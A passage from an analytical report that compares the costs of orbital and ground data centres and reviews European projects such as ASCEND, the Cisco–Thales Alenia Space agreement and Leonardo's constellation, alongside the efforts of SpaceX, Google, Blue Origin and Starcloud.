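Some of the disagreement is only about which costs to count. Deutsche Bank's headline figure, which leaves out chips, is that computing in orbit now costs six times as much as on the ground. That is double the ratio in Wood Mackenzie's *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* (2026). Adding the $21 billion per gigawatt that the bank allows for chips, as the table does, lowers its ratio to 3.3.

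Estimates differ on how much mass must be launched per kilowatt of computing. Van Berkel uses 10 kg, a figure from Elon Musk, and finds that launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, which is small beside the $35–60 billion it costs to build a gigawatt data centre on the ground. Elbert and colleagues' launch cost of $30 billion at today's prices implies 20 kg per kilowatt. In an earlier paper, *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) added up the mass of the panels, radiators, structure and other parts and got 34–59 kg. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching 40 kg instead of 10 kg adds $45,000 per kilowatt, which is more than the chips cost.

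Turyshev's earlier paper also sets a strict test for the combined cost of launch and satellite. That cost per kilogram, multiplied by the satellite's mass per kilowatt, must not exceed the cost per kilowatt of a ground facility. If a ground facility costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt and a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and satellite together can cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's published price for a whole Falcon 9 works out at about $3,360 per kilogram for launch alone. The test leaves out the ground site's electricity bill, which makes it too harsh, and the ground facility's longer life, which makes it too lenient. Turyshev treats the satellite's life separately, calculating that losing 10% of satellites a year over five years would raise the cost of the computing they deliver by 27%.

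Nishball and colleagues estimate that a satellite for 16 Nvidia chips would cost $3.1 million in 2026, including launch but not the chips, about eight times the $382,000 for equivalent space in a ground facility. The ratio rises to 17 per hour of use because the satellite lasts five years instead of fifteen, and investors in the unproven technology want a 15% return instead of about 10%. They expect both differences to shrink and orbit to match the ground on cost around 2040.

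Forethought forecasts parity sooner partly because it assumes cheap satellites. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, it allows only $9,400 per kilowatt for everything except the chips, including launch and replacements. No company has built an orbital data centre for close to that price. Forethought's forecast could still prove right, since SpaceX already mass-produces satellites, but it depends on manufacturing them this cheaply as well as on Starship.

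### Chips limit the saving

Chips cost about the same in orbit as on the ground. In Forethought's model, they account for $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion cost of computing on the ground, so moving to orbit could save at most 32%, even if satellites and launches were free. In the model's optimistic case, the saving is 19%.

Free sunlight saves even less. Nishball and colleagues estimate that an hour of computing on one Nvidia B300 chip costs $2.37 on the ground, of which electricity and all other running costs make up $0.21, or 9%. Electricity's share of the ground cost rises with its price. In the worked example, it is 16% at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and 27% at 20 cents.

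Estimates of the chips' share vary. Van Berkel puts computing hardware at only 35–40% of construction costs, which would leave a larger share that moving to orbit could reduce. But expensive chips are a liability in orbit, where nobody can repair them. Elbert and colleagues calculate that in five to ten years, computing in orbit would cost 1.5 times as much as on the ground if 10% of satellites fail, and 1.8 times as much if 30% do.

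In a recent paper, Turyshev considers a partial remedy in which robots replace the servers every four years but leave the solar panels in place. According to Tomaswick, this would cut the mass to launch by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are expensive.

Chips are also scarce. Nishball and colleagues expect chip factories, not electricity, to limit AI computing for the next few years. While that lasts, a chip Europe sends into orbit is one it cannot use on the ground, so orbital data centres would not increase total computing capacity.

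### Do Europe's energy limits change the answer?

Turyshev warns that his comparison uses American costs and would need local values to apply elsewhere. In Europe, electricity costs more and new grid connections are slow in the main data-centre cities, both of which improve the case for orbit.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, with Europe accounting for about 15%, or roughly 60 TWh. It expected European demand to grow by more than 45 TWh by 2030. Plans have since become more ambitious, and Europe now intends to triple its data-centre capacity within seven years, according to Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026). An extra 45 TWh a year is about 5 GW of continuous power, enough for some 3.8 GW of chips. Running those chips in orbit would take about 32,000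 AI1 satellites, nearly three times the total number of satellites SpaceX has now.

#### Power prices

In the first half of 2025, medium-sized businesses in the EU paid an average of about 19 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity (roughly 22 US cents at $1.15 to the euro), according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. At that price, computing in orbit in the worked example breaks even with computing on the ground if launch costs about $200 per kilogram, which Google's team thinks possible by 2035. Turyshev's recent paper is less favourable to orbit, with break-even at about 25 US cents per kilowatt-hour even if launch costs only $100 per kilogram.

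Operators can choose where to build, so an orbital data centre has to compete with the cheapest well-connected site in Europe rather than with the average price or a site in Dublin or Frankfurt. Businesses in Finland paid about 8 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, orbit costs more in the example even if launches are free, and large data centres usually pay less than medium-sized firms. A service that can tolerate the delay to a satellite can nearly always run in northern Europe. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to cover 3,000 km of fibre, roughly the distance from Lyon to northern Sweden, which is slightly less than the midday delay to a dawn-dusk satellite.

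#### Waiting for a connection

The wait for a grid connection is a better argument for computing in orbit than the price of power. Ember, an energy think tank, reported in 2025 that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin waited seven to ten years on average for a connection. Space Daily (2026) reports waits of five to 15 years in parts of Britain and North America.

Waiting is expensive because AI computing earns so much. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200 MW site six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $2,000–2,500 per kilowatt. In the worked example, with launch at $200 per kilogram and ground power at 10 cents, computing in orbit costs about $6,900 more per kilowatt over five years. Starting about a year and a half earlier would make up the difference, so an operator facing a seven-year queue might reasonably pay it.

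This argument has two weaknesses, the first of which is timing. A project that joins a ten-year queue today would get its connection in 2036, about when Google's team expects launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram. At today's launch and satellite prices, the extra cost of orbit is about ten times what it would be then, and no plausible queue justifies it.

The second is that operators on the ground can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power on site, as American companies increasingly do, mostly with gas. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this power costs 11–17 cents per kilowatt-hour and the facilities $15,000–20,000 per kilowatt. In the worked example, computing there costs $7,700–8,800 a year, no more than in orbit with launch at $200 per kilogram, and operators can order the equipment now. It would cost more in Europe, where gas is more expensive, and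 it would add emissions that the ASCEND study aimed to avoid by moving computing to orbit. Forethought's most expensive ground case, an off-grid site with enough batteries to run on its own, costs $42.5 billion per gigawatt over five years. Orbit would be cheaper than that with launch at $100 per kilogram. Futurum Group, a technology research firm, likewise expects orbit to match the cost of off-grid sites first, while data centres with a grid connection stay cheaper for most work.

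#### Cheaper remedies

Most of Europe's difficulty is getting enough power to particular places, which better siting and stronger grids can address. Turyshev says data centre demand worldwide is also concentrated in a few areas, where connections and transmission lines are often scarcer than energy. Moving some AI work to regions with spare capacity requires fibre and new buildings, which the industry already knows how to provide. New power lines take years to build, but Starship and a satellite factory will also take years.

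Efficiency helps too, though it has not reduced demand so far. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Google cut the energy used per query to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year, while use of AI products grew even faster. Efficiency gains would also help an orbital system by reducing the number of satellites it needs, but they make it risky to launch hardware that must earn back its cost over five years.

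The cost of local opposition is harder to estimate. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, Meta abandoned plans for a huge data centre in 2022 after opponents won the local election. Satellites wouldn't face this kind of local opposition, so if European voters blocked enough projects on the ground, computing in orbit could become attractive even at a price that looks too high today. Nishball and colleagues model a scenario in which construction on the ground stalls after 2028, and find that the costs of computing in orbit and on the ground would be nearly equal by the early 2030s instead of 2040. For this to happen in Europe, opposition would have to block construction in the Nordic countries and Spain as well as in Amsterdam and Dublin.

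The EU's main public project for AI computing is on the ground. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Housing that many B300 chips costs about $2.4 billion on the ground and $19 billion in orbit, excluding the chips themselves, according to Nishball and colleagues' figures for 2026. One gigafactory in orbit would therefore use up most of the fund. The same money would pay for the connections, cooling and buildings of several gigafactories on the ground, where technicians could replace chips as they age.

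### Who says the market will be worth $240–320 billion?

Coverage of the Cisco and Thales Alenia Space announcement included a forecast that computing in space could bring in $240–320 billion a year by 2040, or 10–15% of the world market for AI data centres. *Cisco та Thales Alenia Space оголосили про співпрацю*, a report in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, attributes the forecast only to "market estimates". The same range, share and year appear in Elbert and colleagues' article for the Boston Consulting Group, published on 27 August 2026.

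The forecast comes from the same consultants who expect orbit to remain about 1.5 times as expensive as the ground over the next decade. They think customers will pay extra for three kinds of work: AI tasks that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk or making videos; government and other sensitive data that must stay under national control; and data collected in space. They describe the last two as relatively specialized, so tasks that can wait must account for most of the forecast. They expect such tasks to make up 40–45% of the AI data-centre market by 2030.

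Those tasks give the forecast little support. A company that can wait for its translations could have them done in orbit, but it has no obvious reason to pay 50% more for that when a data centre in Finland could do them equally well. The forecast becomes plausible if ground capacity runs short or if costs fall much faster than in the paper's central case. In a more aggressive scenario in the paper, cheap Starship launches and larger satellites bring the cost of computing in orbit to within 10–20% of the cost on the ground.

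The forecast also assumes that AI data centres will take in more than $2 trillion a year in 2040, since it values 10–15% of that market at $240–320 billion. By comparison, the European Space Policy Institute in Vienna (ESPI, 2025) cites €535 billion for the whole data-centre market in 2030. The $240–320 billion is worldwide revenue, so it does not show how much would go to European companies or whether any of it would be profit.

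Other forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more. Futurum Group thinks orbit is economically justified for about $1 trillion of the investment in AI computing expected by 2030. That figure measures spending that might suit orbit, not sales. MarketsandMarkets' *Space-based Data Center Market* predicts a market of $28 billion in 2040, up from $0.11 billion in 2026, and gives the annual growth rate as 18.3%. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 18.3% a year would produce a market of only about $1.2 billion in 2040, and reaching $28 billion would take nearly 49% a year.

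## What has Europe studied and started so far?

Europe's main study of orbital data centres, ASCEND, began in January 2023, three years before SpaceX applied for its licence. The study was motivated by carbon emissions, and concluded that data centres in orbit could be cleaner than those on the ground if Europe first developed a rocket with a tenth of today's emissions. Most other European work has gone into small computers that process satellite observations. Cisco and Thales Alenia Space have a new plan for a data centre in orbit, but so far they have only agreed to design one.

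### ASCEND

ASCEND stands for Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emission and Data sovereignty. The EU funded the study through its research programme, Horizon Europe. The Next Web (2024) reported that the study took 16 months and cost €2 million. By comparison, the European Commission's fund for AI gigafactories on the ground is €20 billion.

Thales Alenia Space led a group of nine organisations, listed in *Reducing environmental and energy costs Space-based data centres* by DLR, the German space agency. The climate consultancy Carbone 4 and the Flemish research institute VITO covered the environment. Orange Business, CloudFerro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributed cloud computing, and ArianeGroup contributed rockets. Thales Alenia Space, DLR and Airbus Defence and Space worked on the orbital systems.

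The group studied whether building and launching data centres would cause much lower carbon emissions than running them on the ground, and whether Europe could launch them, assemble them with robots and operate them. The project's official description was less neutral about the first question. According to CORDIS's *Data centres… in space*, a page in the EU's research database, the goal was to demonstrate that orbit "will substantially lower the carbon footprint of digitalization". Several partners also stood to sell the rockets, modules or cloud services, which is a reason to take the conditions attached to the results seriously, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

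#### From 10 MW to 1 GW

The partners chose a modular system at an altitude of about 1,400 km. Robots would assemble it using techniques from EROSS IOD, a European demonstration of robotic servicing that Thales Alenia Space also leads. Lasers would connect the modules, and radio would carry most of the traffic to the ground.

Damien Dumestier, who managed the study at Thales Alenia Space, gave the capacity targets in a CNBC interview that NBC Washington republished. The first step would be 13 building blocks with a total capacity of 10 MW in 2036. Each block would have a surface area of 6,300 square metres and need one launch, and 1,300 blocks would supply 1 GW by 2050, according to Fudzilla's *Europe is considering moving server farms to space*, which drew on the same interview.

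A block would therefore supply about 770 kW, as much as six or seven of SpaceX's AI1 satellites. At the efficiency Forethought assumes, solar cells for that much power would cover less than half of the block's surface, leaving room for radiators and spare cells. In *Lower emissions and reinforced digital sovereignty*, an interview on the research site of the telecom company Orange, Dumestier described a rocket that could lift 35 tonnes to 1,400 km. If each launch carries one block, the design can weigh at most about 45 kg per kilowatt. This is near the middle of Turyshev's range of 34–59 kg and about three times what SpaceX promises for AI1, so ASCEND's mass assumption is more cautious than SpaceX's.

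Thales Alenia Space's technology director, in Intelligent Data Centres' *Beyond Earth*, described stacked elements cooled by heat pumps and radiators. A heat pump makes the radiator hotter than the coolant, so the radiator can be smaller, but the pump needs electricity. If an ideal pump raised the temperature of the heat from 1 MW of chips from 40 °C to 80 °C, then on Forethought's figures the radiator would shrink from 1,155 to about 760 square metres, but the pump would need about 470 square metres of extra solar cells. A real pump would need more. Heat pumps are therefore worthwhile only if radiators are much heavier per square metre than solar panels, as the radiators flown so far have been.

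Dumestier justified the altitude by saying there is little debris there. But radiation is even stronger than at 800 km, and the operator would have to remove every dead module. The official project report, CORDIS's *Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emissions and Data sovereignty*, recommends further analysis of whether computer hardware can provide the same level of service in space as on the ground.

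One gigawatt is also small compared with Europe's needs. In its press release on the results, Thales Alenia Space (2024) put the data centre market at 23 GW by 2030. ASCEND's 2050 target is about 4% of that, yet Dumestier told CNBC that it would significantly affect the digital sector's energy use.

#### A rocket ten times cleaner

Carbone 4 calculated in *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* that more than 70% of an orbital data centre's emissions come from getting it into orbit, including making the rocket and making and burning the propellant. Dumestier told Orange that about 80% of a ground-based data centre's emissions come from operating it. Moving to orbit therefore replaces emissions from electricity with emissions from launches. Carbone 4 concluded that a significant saving would require cutting the rocket's lifetime emissions per kilogram of payload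 to a tenth.

The carbon case for orbital data centres fails without such a rocket, and how badly it fails depends on which rocket the 70% figure assumes. If the figure assumes today's rockets, a tenfold improvement would cut an orbital data centre's total footprint by about 63%, and a twofold improvement would cut it by only 35%. If it already assumes the clean rocket, using today's rockets would multiply the total by more than seven, and the footprint would almost certainly be larger than that of a data centre on the ground.

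European electricity is also getting cleaner, so data centres in space will have to compete with lower emissions on the ground. If all of a ground data centre's operating emissions come from electricity, using power with three-quarters less carbon would cut its total carbon footprint by about 60%. The EU aims for net-zero emissions by 2050, the year in which ASCEND hoped to reach 1 GW.

Carbone 4 acknowledged several gaps in its own work:

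- It did not count the effects of rocket emissions in the upper atmosphere.
- It could not study whether extra computing capacity would encourage people to use more data.
- It did not examine what else a new heavy rocket might launch.
- The footprint of the copper, cobalt, rare earths and other raw materials remained uncertain.

The first three would probably all count against orbit. Carbone 4 added that the project makes sense only for data exchange that societies need, not for copying every digital application into space. The press release included the condition about the rocket but none of these gaps. In it, Thales Alenia Space's chief technical officer, Christophe Valorge, called orbit "a more eco-friendly and sovereign solution".

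The partners judged that a suitable rocket was feasible, based on ArianeGroup's work and on PROTEIN, a study for the European Space Agency (ESA). Dumestier described a vehicle that could fly up to 50 times but acknowledged that nobody had built one.

#### The business case

Thales Alenia Space said the study had confirmed that the project was economically viable, with a return of several billion euros by 2050. CORDIS mentions a potential market of tens of billions. Neither gives the amount Europe would have to invest.

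If every block weighed the full 35 tonnes, 1,300 of them would weigh 45,500 tonnes and cost about $68 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram, or $9 billion at $200. A profit of several billion euros therefore depends on a launch price far below today's. After the first 13 blocks in 2036, the operator would also need about 92 launches a year to reach 1,300 by 2050, not counting replacements.

The official report is more restrained than the press release. It calls the results encouraging but says they "need to be consolidated in further studies" and that the business plan needs more work.

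Latvia Space's *Space data centres*, a repost of a Euronews article, quotes Kevin Restivo, who leads research on European data centres at the property consultancy CBRE. He called the idea "a figment of the imagination more than reality right now", though he thought the research worthwhile. He expected the shortage of power in big cities to push data centres into parts of Europe that had never had them. Microsoft, for example, had bought land in Yorkshire with a power supply already secured.

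### What followed the study?

After the study, Dumestier told Orange that follow-up work for 2024 and 2025 was under discussion with European agencies. He planned a proof of concept in orbit in 2031 and a first data centre by 2036. The introduction to the interview gives 2050 for the first data centre, but in his answers Dumestier gives 2050 for the full gigawatt.

In January 2025, ESA published the summary of a contract study on "space data centers" (ESA, 2025). Despite its title, the study was about networked edge computing, which is closer to in-orbit processing than to the gigawatt of capacity ASCEND envisaged. The contractors defined uses, had an advisory board from industry and universities check the requirements, and designed a generic system. They then built a simulation in Excel to compare costs and performance.

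In November 2025, ESPI recommended a similar order of work. It saw near-term opportunities in improving in-orbit processing and connecting satellites to cloud services, and proposed testing the components through existing ESA and Commission programmes. It also wanted the EU's 2028–2034 budget to include a larger initiative that would build on ASCEND, with a phased plan that could lead to commercial use.

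By 2026, the main doubt was about money. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) called launch costs "a key constraint" on any infrastructure in orbit. On 13 May, participants at an EU workshop discussed every stage of an orbital data centre, from deployment and security to maintenance and financing. EU Space's *Orbital data centres workshop* reports that questions about cost, revenue and risk still had no credible answers, and that without them even technically sound concepts would struggle to get past the demonstrator stage. Two years earlier, ASCEND had announced that the project was economically viable.

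### What have Cisco and Thales Alenia Space agreed?

Cisco and Thales Alenia Space signed their agreement on 2 December 2026, according to *Europeisk satellitt-samarbeid kan gi Musk konkurranse om datasenter i rommet* (Seglsten, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi. The headline says that the partnership could give Musk competition, and a caption says that the companies will build the infrastructure. The press release, as reported in *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space to design Europe's orbital computing infrastructure* (Evertiq, 2026), states a more limited objective, to "conceive" a system that works together with networks on Earth.

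Thales Alenia Space, owned by the French company Thales (67%) and the Italian company Leonardo (33%), brings experience in designing and making spacecraft, and Cisco networking and security. Cisco's part matters because an orbital data centre is useful only if customers can reach it as easily as a server on the ground. The partners want to connect orbital data centres with ground servers for communications, security, monitoring and control, according to NeoTeo's *Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan orbital computing* (2026).

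Cisco is an American company, which complicates any claim to European independence. Before Cisco, Thales Alenia Space partnered with Microsoft, another American company, on orbital computing in 2022.

The companies name four engineering problems that any orbital data centre faces: constant power, heating and cooling, protection from radiation, and built-in spares. They have not published detailed solutions.

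#### Two dates and three kinds of computing

NeoTeo, citing Reuters, reports that Thales Alenia Space hopes to have an initial computing capability in orbit by 2030, with full operation in the early 2030s. The first date is a year before the proof of concept that Dumestier planned after ASCEND, and the second is several years before his first data centre in 2036.

The simplest explanation for the faster schedule is that the new system is smaller. Europe is very unlikely to develop ASCEND's heavy rocket in time for a first deployment by 2030, so that deployment would have to do without the tenfold cut in launch emissions on which the carbon case depended. The partners describe their system as energy-efficient, but launching an energy-efficient satellite can still produce large carbon emissions.

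The planned scope covers orbital data centres, AI processing in orbit and space edge computing. Reuters reported talks with cloud providers, satellite operators and defence ministries. A satellite operator may need only in-orbit processing, while a cloud provider would want a full orbital data centre. The press release promises "data center capabilities for any use case across any industry" but does not specify which of these would come first. The partners could probably meet the 2030 date with in-orbit processing alone.

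#### What is missing?

Neither Evertiq nor NeoTeo reports a budget, the number of satellites, their computing power, an orbit, a launcher or a signed customer. The talks Reuters mentioned are with potential customers. The announcement also does not identify who would supply the AI chips or run the cloud service. ASCEND had, at least nominally, Hewlett Packard Enterprise for servers, Orange and CloudFerro for cloud services and ArianeGroup for launches.

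The budget matters most, because even a small system would be expensive for Thales Alenia Space, which had revenue of about €2.2 billion in 2023. ASCEND's first step was 10 MW. Satellites for that would cost about $500 million at the $50,000 per kilowatt that Deutsche Bank expects for general-purpose satellites in 2027. Chips would add roughly $256 million at Forethought's price, and launches would cost extra. Thales Alenia Space would probably need public money, a large customer or a richer partner. Cisco is far larger but has not said what it will spend.

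The agreement is only a few days old, so it would be unfair to expect all these details yet. But until the partners commit to a number of satellites and book a launch, the plan is a design agreement and isn't directly comparable with Starmind, which is a licensed constellation.

### Is it "Europe's first"?

The partners call their system "Europe's first secure, resilient and energy efficient space computing infrastructure". This is wrong if it means the first European design, because ASCEND produced an architecture in 2024 and ESA's contractors produced another by January 2025. It is also wrong if it means the first European computer to process data in orbit, since Thales Alenia Space itself announced one in 2022. The claim could become true if it means a satellite network that sells computing to users on Earth, once that network exists. The adjectives also make the claim harder to disprove,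 because the companies could argue that an earlier system was not secure or resilient.

The table lists the main smaller projects. All of them are in-orbit processing.

| Project | Status | Computing hardware | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station payload (Thales Alenia Space, Microsoft) | Announced in 2022; dated 2024 in company slides | One computer with Earth-observation sensors | No figure given |
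| AI-eXpress (Planetek Italia) | First generation complete by December 2025 | Satellites able to run AI models | ESA support, amount not given |
| CEOS2030 (French consortium) | Announced in July 2025 | On-board AI computer in development | French state support, amount not given |
| Sterna and Morus (on ESA's project list) | In development | Small Nvidia Jetson modules | No figure given |
| Leonardo's constellation | First launches planned for late 2027 | About 20 satellites with on-board processing | Nearly €500 million |

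#### The Space Station payload

Thales Alenia Space and Microsoft planned to test a computer on the International Space Station in 2023, SpaceNews reported. It would come with software for running applications and sensors that observe the Earth. Developers would write programs for it through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to the Spanish space industry site Proespacio. Hervé Derrey, then head of Thales Alenia Space, spoke of a "seamless world between space and digital" in ASDNews' *Thales Alenia Space With Help from Microsoft Demo On-Orbit* (2022).

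The payload seems to have arrived later than planned. Slides from Thales Alenia Space (2025) list IMAGIN-e, apparently this payload, with the date 2024. The station supplies its power and cooling, so the payload can test software and processors but not the parts of an orbital data centre that are hardest to build.

It was meant to analyse climate data where the sensors collect it. The cloud connection could still be useful for a later data centre, because customers who can already send programs to a computer in orbit through an ordinary cloud account would have little new to learn if the computer became larger.

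#### AI-eXpress and ESA's cloud in space

The Italian company Planetek Italia leads AI-eXpress, a group of satellites supported by ESA's InCubed programme for commercial projects. The launch of AIX-1 Plus completed the group's first generation (ESA Φ-Lab, 2025).

Customers rent the satellites as a service. They can order images and analysis, or install their own programs from what the organisers call a "Space App Store". The satellites carry TerraMind, an AI model from IBM Research Europe and ESA Φ-Lab that interprets many kinds of Earth-observation data. It can learn a new task from a few examples, so a ship-detection service, for instance, would not need to train and upload a whole new model.

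AI-eXpress stays in contact between passes over ground stations through the OneWeb communications constellation, which provides a slow connection day and night. That is enough for commands, but an orbital data centre would also need a fast connection for its customers' data.

ESA Φ-Lab sees the satellites as a step towards "Cognitive Cloud Computing in Space", in which constellations from different operators would share data and work as a single network. This is still a research aim. Even if it succeeds, most of the computing would still process satellite observations, so it would do little to relieve Europe's electricity grids.

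#### Leonardo's military cloud

Leonardo's project has the largest investment of these. In February 2026, Marco Brancati, technical director of the company's space division, told a conference in California that Leonardo would spend nearly half a billion euros of its own money on a constellation of about 20 satellites, SatNews reported. The satellites would carry radar or optical cameras, process their own data and exchange it by laser. Leonardo aimed to finish its critical design review by June and start launching in late 2027.

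The same talk covered the Military Space Cloud Architecture, a plan to use satellites as computers in a military network. An officer would learn that a satellite had spotted a tank or a missile launch without waiting for a ground station to process terabytes of raw data. The half billion euros is for the constellation, not the military cloud. Brancati also mentioned davinci-2, an upgraded supercomputer, but its predecessor, davinci-1, is on the ground in Genoa, so the upgrade is weak evidence of computing power in orbit.

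Armed forces may pay a lot for an answer that arrives minutes earlier over a network their own government controls, so the military case for data centres in space does not depend on cheap electricity in orbit.

Leonardo also owns a third of Thales Alenia Space, and the two companies' plans could overlap. Leonardo, Thales and Airbus plan to merge their space businesses in a deal known as Project Bromo, according to SatNews, which interprets Leonardo's cloud as a way to protect Italy's position in the new company. If the merger goes ahead, a single group would control both Leonardo's constellation and Cisco's European partner.

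#### Smaller companies

Smaller European companies mostly supply the computers and software. STEEL Electronique, a subsidiary of ACTIA Aerospace, leads CEOS2030, a French project to develop on-board AI for observation satellites. Its partners include the software firm Tarides, the chip designer IP-Maker and Thales Alenia Space. The French government supports the project through its France 2030 investment plan, according to ELSYS Design's *CEOS2030, Space Edge Computing Solution* (2025).

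European start-ups have also worked with American cloud companies. In 2022 Amazon Web Services announced that it had run its software in orbit on a computer from the Swedish company Unibap, aboard a satellite of the Italian company D-Orbit. The software analysed images and reduced the amount of data the satellite had to send to Earth.

A separate project, also called ASCEND, is developing two on-board computers for small satellites. ESA's *Neuromorphic AI Onboard* describes the smaller one, Sterna, as built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX. The larger one, Morus, is to use the more powerful Jetson AGX Orin and Jetson Thor. An Orin NX draws a few tens of watts at most, thousands of times less than the chips on one AI1 satellite. But building such computers gives companies experience with radiation, software updates and heat in orbit.

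## How does Europe compare with SpaceX, Blue Origin, Google, Starcloud and China?

Europe is behind the United States and China, but their lead in orbit so far consists of five American data-centre chips on two satellites and a dozen small Chinese computing satellites. Four of the five American chips are Google's, and only one of those can run at a time, so the American chips in use draw less than 2 kW in total. The difference in plans is far larger. SpaceX has a licence for up to a million satellites and wants to launch the first, carrying a full rack of AI chips, in 2027. Cisco and Thales Alenia Space have not yet said how many satellites they need.

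### SpaceX

SpaceX is the only company with an American licence for an orbital data centre, but it has not launched one. It has a design, the 120 kW AI1, and Musk has said the first one could reach orbit as soon as the third quarter of 2027, as Riley reported in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (2026). That would be about six years before the FCC's first deadline.

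*Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to launch the satellites on Starship. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per tonne, an AI1 would weigh about two tonnes, which the smaller Falcon 9 could easily lift if the folded satellite fits inside the rocket's nose. A delay to Starship would therefore hurt the constellation much more than it would hurt the first test.

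#### The computer

On 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it designed with SpaceX for these satellites. It links 72 of Nvidia's Rubin graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the AI work, with 36 general-purpose processors, the same numbers as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack for data centres on the ground. The space version takes up a third as much room, tolerates more radiation and can recover after a particle flips a bit, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). StorageReview reports that the orbital and ground systems will share an architecture and software, so developers should be able to run the same AI models on either.

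Spacecraft usually carry chips several generations old, because engineers take years to test them. Flying current chips would give SpaceX much more computing per satellite, but the chips would be less thoroughly tested. StorageReview calls the orbital part of Nvidia's work with SpaceX the "more speculative half". Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, suspects that Nvidia timed the announcement to please investors, since its shares had fallen by about 30% in six months. Nobody has yet flown the computer, and Nvidia proposes to cool it with pumped liquid and fold-out radiators, the method SpaceX had already described.

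#### Money and customers

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June, about 30 times Thales Alenia Space's annual revenue. Riley reports that orbital data centres were part of SpaceX's pitch to investors, but the money is for the whole company, and SpaceX has not published a budget for Starmind.

SpaceX is also spending heavily on AI chips. In November Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of debt to pay for its Vera Rubin chips and related equipment, which are due for delivery in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA and SpaceX Plan Vera Rubin Platform for Starmind Satellites* (2026). At the chip price Forethought assumes, $44 billion would buy enough chips for about 1.7 GW of computing, as much as 14,000 AI1 satellites would hold. Since SpaceX does not expect to launch any of these satellites by the middle of 2027, nearly all of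 the chips must be for use on the ground.

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February, shortly after applying for the licence, so xAI's chatbot Grok could use the first satellites even if no one else wanted to. Having its own customer makes it easier for SpaceX to start, but does not show that anyone else would pay what it charges.

### Blue Origin

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for Project Sunrise, a network of up to 51,600 data-centre satellites. If each satellite had the power of an AI1, the network would supply about 6 GW, six times what ASCEND hoped to reach by 2050. The FCC has not approved the application, and Blue Origin has not launched any of the satellites.

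EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026) reports that Blue Origin wants to start deploying TeraWave, a communications network, in the fourth quarter of 2027. This is the company's nearest date for a constellation of its own. TeraWave could later carry data for Project Sunrise, but it will not do customers' computing.

An application costs very little compared with a satellite, so the figure of 51,600 is weak evidence of what Blue Origin will build. Amazon, which Bezos founded, made a similar point about its rival SpaceX in a petition against Starmind, also filed in March, calling it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan", Riley reports. Amazon and Blue Origin are separate companies, but the criticism fits Project Sunrise at least as well, since SpaceX has published a satellite design and a launch date.

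Blue Origin's firmest commitment in this field is to launch Google's satellites. In November it signed an agreement to carry them on its large New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

### Google

Google has done less than SpaceX to prepare for a large constellation but more to test its chips. It announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and called it a "moonshot" (Beals, 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*). It built its prototype with Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth from orbit, and launched it on 1 October 2026 aboard a Falcon 9 with more than 100 other spacecraft.

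Engineers spent about three weeks switching on the satellite's systems one by one. At the end of October they sent the first request, for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU in orbit. The satellite, which already had Google's Gemma 4 model on board, sent down the poem as it passed over Svalbard. The team then asked for limericks and a report on the condition of the computing equipment, and everything worked, 新智元 reports.

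The test showed that a Google data-centre chip can survive a launch, start up, run a language model and return the answer. Project leader Travis Beals had called the satellite "a very minimal test" (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). It flies alone, so it cannot test the formation flying and laser links between satellites that set Google's design apart from the others. Its runs last about 20 minutes, slightly longer than the 15 Google had planned. Beals said the radiators were among the heaviest parts of even this low-powered satellite.

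Google hopes to operate the satellite for a year. Its laboratory tests suggested that a TPU running constantly would have about nine silent errors a year. If one TPU ran for 20 minutes of each orbit of about 95 minutes, Google should expect only about two errors in the year, too few to estimate the error rate reliably. A year in orbit would still help show whether the chips and their cooling wear out.

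Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. The satellites it plans to launch on New Glenn in 2029 are each meant to have about as much computing capacity as a data-centre rack, which is roughly what SpaceX plans for AI1 two years earlier. Google has not said whether or when it would offer a commercial service. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proved much of the technology.

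### Starcloud

Starcloud, a start-up in Washington state, put a data-centre chip into orbit eleven months before Google did. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, went up in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a GPU that many data centres use. OODA Loop's *Greetings, earthlings* describes the chip as 100 times more powerful than any GPU previously in space. Within about a month, the satellite was answering questions with an earlier version of Google's Gemma model, and it then trained nanoGPT, a very small model.

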